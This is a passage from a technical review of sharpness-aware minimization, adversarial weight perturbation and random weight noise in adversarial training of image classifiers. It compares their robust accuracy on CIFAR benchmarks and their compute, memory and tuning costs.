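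### Robustness from SAM alone

SAM can also make a network more resistant to attacks on its inputs, even though it trains only on clean images. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with SAM on CIFAR-100 had 25.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 3.4% for a network trained with Adam, a widely used optimizer. Clean accuracy also rose, from 76.0% to 78.7%.

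The choice of baseline exaggerates SAM's 22-point gain in robust accuracy. SAM usually runs on top of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and it adds 14 points over a network trained with plain SGD, which had 11.4% robust accuracy.

The attack is also very weak. Its ℓ2 bound is 32/255, a quarter of the bound in Wu and colleagues' ℓ2 experiments. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by only about 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 255. Under the same attack, a model trained against ℓ2 attacks of only 16/255 had 57.9% robust accuracy, more than twice SAM's. Its clean accuracy was 74.3%, 4.4 points below SAM's.

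On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report 31.7% for SGD, 51.8% for SAM with a radius of 0.4, and 84.8% for ℓ2 adversarial training, which AWP raised to 86.3%. Two of their tables give different figures, 47.8% and 57.8%, for what appears to be the same SAM setting, but even the higher one is far below the figure for adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAM with two optimizers, two variants of SAM, adversarial training and AWP, but none of their experiments included random weight noise. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the gain in robustness requires an ascent direction. Any method that makes the network less sensitive to changes in its weights might produce some of the gain.

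Their theory leaves the same question open. It uses a linear classifier with one reliable feature, which a small attack can't reverse, and many weak features that an attack can. They prove that SAM gives the reliable feature a larger share of the weight. A one-dimensional version of the argument shows that random noise could do this too. Suppose the perturbation changes only the weight w₁ on the reliable feature, by at most ε. The loss in this model has a single valley as w₁ varies, so the worst case is always at one end of the interval, and the best w₁ for SAM satisfies

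$$L(w_1+\epsilon)=L(w_1-\epsilon).$$

If the perturbation is instead uniform noise on the same interval, the average loss has derivative [L(w₁+ε) − L(w₁−ε)]/(2ε), which is zero under the same condition, so both methods give the same w₁. With many weights, the two methods would usually give different solutions, but this explanation does not depend on finding the worst direction.

### What limits the transfer to adversarial training

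Networks trained on clean images can tolerate more weight noise than adversarially trained ones. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 runs, training loss fell almost to zero with or without SAM, so a perturbation could make training harder and still leave a network that fitted its data. Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained network never fitted its attacked training images that well, and large noise makes the fit worse. ImageNet training is closer to adversarial training because networks there also fit their training data incompletely. Mixing in the clean gradient helped a great deal on ImageNet, so it is the most promising of these repairs to try with adversarial training.

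Combining mixing with an input attack isn't straightforward, however. Half of the update uses noisy weights and half uses clean ones, and the worst inputs for one network may not be the worst for the other. A single attack would leave one half of the update with weaker adversarial examples, particularly when the noise is large. Attacking both networks avoids this but requires a second run of PGD. The convergence bounds don't cover mixing with an input attack, since they assume a smooth loss that doesn't change with an attack.

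Experiments without adversarial training also provide little evidence about robust overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 1,000-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, the test errors of the best and last checkpoints differed by at most 0.1 points, both for SAM and for plain training. With so little late decline, these runs can't test whether weight perturbation prevents one, which is the effect that accounts for most of AWP's gain at the last checkpoint. Jacobson and colleagues did see a late decline, which large random noise prevented, but it was in resistance to noisy weights.

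The finding about batches seems more likely to carry over to adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks still have substantial losses on many training images, so their gradients should vary between batches at least as much as in clean training, and much of AWP's shift should be specific to each batch. If so, AWP, like SAM, would lose most of its benefit when its shift came from a different batch. None of the AWP experiments described here included this test, although it would need only a small change to the training code.

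## What each method costs to compute

Random weight noise has mostly done worse than AWP in adversarial training, so the main reason to use it there is to save time by skipping the ascent step. The share of training time saved depends on how long the rest of each training step takes, and most of that time is spent generating adversarial images.

### Passes per training step

PGD-10 adversarial training takes 11 forward-backward passes per batch, ten of them for the attack. Random weight perturbation adds no passes, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds one. The table lists the number of passes for attacks of different lengths.

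| Training | Plain or with random noise | With one ascent step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (clean images) | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Single-step (FGSM) | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| PGD-20 | 21 | 22 | 5% |

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports an overhead of about 8% for AWP with its default settings, close to the 9% in the table. Using random noise instead of AWP therefore halves the computation when training on clean images, but reduces it by only a twelfth when training with PGD-10.

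The 9% applies to plain adversarial training. TRADES computes its loss on both the clean images and their attacked copies, so its update and AWP's ascent step each take two passes. AWP therefore raises the total from about 12 passes to 14, an increase of 17%.

The time that noise saves is also harder to use in adversarial training. On clean images, it could go toward more epochs. *SAMPa* (Xie, Pethick and Cevher, 2024) gave plain training 400 epochs and SAM 200, to equalize the number of gradients computed. SAM was still more accurate on CIFAR-100, averaging 78.90% over five networks against 77.92%. With PGD-10, skipping the ascent step would free enough time for only about 18 epochs on top of 200. Plain adversarial training starts to overfit at around epoch 100, so those extra epochs would probably not help.

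### Measured times

Passes take different amounts of time because an attack pass needs gradients only for the images, while an update pass needs them for the weights. Each training step also includes time to load data.

The timings from Lin and colleagues nevertheless fit the pass counts well. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, an epoch took 11.0 seconds with FGSM, 16.4 with PGD-2 and 59.1 with PGD-10. Each attack step added about 5.3 seconds, and the rest of the epoch took 5.7. If AWP's ascent pass takes about as long, it would add 9% or 10% to PGD-10 training time and about 50% to FGSM training time.

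Counting passes predicts training time much less accurately in *Ignition Phase* (2025), which timed a ResNet-50 on an RTX 4090D. An epoch took 19.25 seconds on clean images and 123.85 seconds with PGD-20, which is 6.4 times as long instead of the expected 21. Each attack step added only about 5.2 seconds per epoch. An ascent pass needs weight gradients but no new data, so it should take between 5.2 and 19.25 seconds per epoch. AWP would then add 4% to 16% to the training time, compared with the 5% estimated by counting passes. *Ignition Phase* proposes beginning with ordinary training. Replacing the first 10 of 100 adversarial epochs with clean ones saves 8.45% of the time, which might offset the time AWP adds.

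Estimates of SAM's overhead on clean images also vary. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 30%, although SAM adds a full pass. This would be possible if about 70% of the time in a plain training step were spent on other work, such as loading images. Xie and colleagues' timings suggest that SAM at least doubles training time, from 22.7 milliseconds per batch, or eight to nine seconds per epoch, to 18.81 seconds per epoch.

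### More ascent steps

With PGD-10, AWP takes 16 passes with five ascent steps and 21 with ten. Alternating between the two attacks takes even more because each round repeats the attack on the images. Two rounds take 23 passes and three take 34, more than three times as many as plain adversarial training. AWP adds little computation only if one ascent step is enough, and Wu and colleagues found little or no improvement from using more steps or rounds.

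The loss-thresholded method uses up to ten ascent steps, so it can also take 21 passes. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* points out that extra steps add no computation once the search stops early, but gives no timings. The search continues if even one image out of 128 has a low loss, so stopping early probably saves time mainly at the start of training.

Accuracy levelled off at seven steps, so a limit of seven would reduce the maximum to 18 passes. On the Wide ResNet with plain adversarial training, AWP gains about 1.5 points under AutoAttack with one extra pass. The threshold gains another point with up to nine more passes. Most of those nine passes may be unnecessary, because the companion paper's version with a single ascent step takes 12 passes and had nearly the same PGD-20 accuracy on the smaller network.

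### Cheaper ascent steps

Lin and colleagues' layer-aware method adds adversarial weight perturbation to single-step adversarial training without an extra pass. FGSM already runs backward through the network to find the gradient for the images, and the same computation can provide the gradient for the weights. The method uses both gradients at once and takes 11.8 seconds per epoch, 7% more than FGSM alone. Random noise would therefore save little time over this method, although avoiding an extra pass should otherwise help most in single-step training, where the attack is so short.

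Computing the weight perturbation in a separate pass brought no benefit over using a shared gradient. With an attack bound of 16/255, the separate-pass version scored 15.72% under AutoAttack, against 15.69% for the shared-gradient version, and had almost six points lower clean accuracy. With a shared gradient, switching to random noise would save at most 0.8 seconds per epoch.

Similarly, AWP could take its weight gradient from the last attack step of PGD-10. The images would be one step short of their final versions, which may matter little. In TRADES, however, the attack increases only the difference between predictions, so this gradient would leave out the clean loss. If the shortcut worked, AWP would need 11 passes, the same as random noise, but none of the experiments described here tests it.

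Reusing a gradient from an earlier batch seems to work badly. Xie and colleagues tried a version of SAM that takes its ascent step along the gradient from the previous update, so it needs no extra pass. A small Wide ResNet trained this way reached 95.41% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, below both SAM (95.98%) and plain training (95.71%). The old gradient comes from a different batch, and SAM loses most of its benefit when its ascent and update steps use different batches.

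Starting AWP later in training could also reduce its overhead. On clean images, SAM helped even when used for only about the last tenth of training. If AWP worked as well when used only in the second half of training, roughly when robust overfitting sets in, its overhead would fall to about 4.5%.

### Noise methods that cost more than AWP

Random noise takes little compute by itself, but some methods need extra derivatives to make it work, and these add training time. On an A100 graphics card, Jin and colleagues measured 1,666 seconds per epoch for TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10. Their Taylor-expansion method took 2,161 seconds with first-order terms and 2,362 with both first- and second-order terms. Over 200 epochs, TRADES would take 93 hours and the full method 131 hours.

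The table compares each method's computation with its gain in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, all for the same network and training attack. Jin and colleagues did not time AWP, so AWP's computation figure comes from counting passes.

| Added to TRADES | Gain (points) | Added time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 12.9 GB |
| First-order terms | 1.0 | 30% | 20.6 GB |
| First- and second-order terms | 1.2 | 42% | 26.4 GB |
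| AWP | 3.2 | about 17% | not reported |

For each 10% of added training time, the Taylor method gains about 0.3 points and AWP about 1.9. AWP's ascent step would have to more than double the training time for the Taylor method to gain more per unit of added time. The second-order terms add 201 seconds per epoch and 5.8 GB of memory but gain only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 they lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 28.1% to 27.9%. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the growth in time and memory "cannot be ignored".

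Mixed noise, which averages gradients computed with and without weight noise, is also less attractive when training includes an attack. On clean images it takes two passes per update, the same as SAM. In PGD-10 training, each of the two batches that Li and colleagues use would need its own attack, so an update would take 22 passes, compared with 12 for AWP. Using one attacked batch for both gradients would reduce this to 12 but weaken the attack.

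### Memory and parallel computation

AWP has to store either its perturbation or a copy of the original weights until it restores those weights. This takes little memory for the networks used here. A WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million weights, so a copy in 32-bit precision takes about 185 MB, or 1.4% of the memory that TRADES uses. Most of the remaining memory holds the intermediate results for each batch of images.

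The memory used by the copy matters more for very large models. With 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the copy takes 14 GB. Random noise doesn't need a stored copy, because the computer can regenerate the same numbers from their seed. *Flat-LoRA* (2024), a method for fine-tuning large models, stores only the seed and one norm per filter.

When training on clean images, random weight noise is also easier to parallelize than SAM. The two gradients in mixed noise don't depend on each other, so two processors can compute them at once. Li and colleagues therefore count the method's training time as equal to that of plain training. SAM has to compute its gradients one after the other because the second depends on the first.

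Xie and colleagues split the work between two processors. While one computes the update for the current batch, the other estimates the next weights and computes the ascent gradient at them for the next batch. The cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one stayed above 0.99 throughout training. This method cut the time per epoch from 18.81 to 10.94 seconds without reducing accuracy. Total processor time rose by 16%, because both processors were busy for the whole 10.94 seconds.

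The same method would speed up AWP only slightly, cutting the time per update from 12 passes to 11 with PGD-10. The second processor would take 11 passes to attack the next batch and then compute its ascent gradient, while the first would finish its single update pass and wait.

### The cost of choosing a perturbation size

Tuning γ can easily take more time than the ascent steps. At Jin and colleagues' training speed, AWP's extra passes add about 15 hours to a 93-hour TRADES run on the Wide ResNet. Trying one more value of γ takes another full run of about 108 hours, seven times as long as the ascent steps.

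AWP is fairly easy to tune. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, γ between 0.001 and 0.005 improved both plain adversarial training and TRADES, so a search that triples γ at each step would find a useful value. For plain noise, the same search could skip the untested range between 0.3 and 0.6. Choosing γ from plots of the loss surface would be slow. On an RTX 2080 Ti, Wu and colleagues needed about two hours to plot a single network's loss along one direction and about four days to plot it over a plane.

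Noise can take less compute to tune than SAM in training on clean images. Li and colleagues tried seven radii for SAM and four sizes for noise. A SAM run takes twice as long as a plain one, so the SAM search used as much compute as 14 plain training runs, and the noise search used as much as four. With PGD-10, the same searches would use as much as 7.6 and four plain PGD-10 runs, and almost all of the difference would come from the number of values tried.

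Variants of both methods add more settings. The loss-thresholded method needs a threshold as well as γ, with different values for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Taylor method needs a weight for its penalties, and Jin and colleagues tried ten settings for it. Lin and colleagues had to retune their step size for each attack bound, from 0.002 at 8/255 to 0.3 at 32/255.

Tuning on a small network keeps these searches practical. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured for PGD-10, a 200-epoch run takes about 3.3 hours, so trying seven values of γ with AWP would take about a day.
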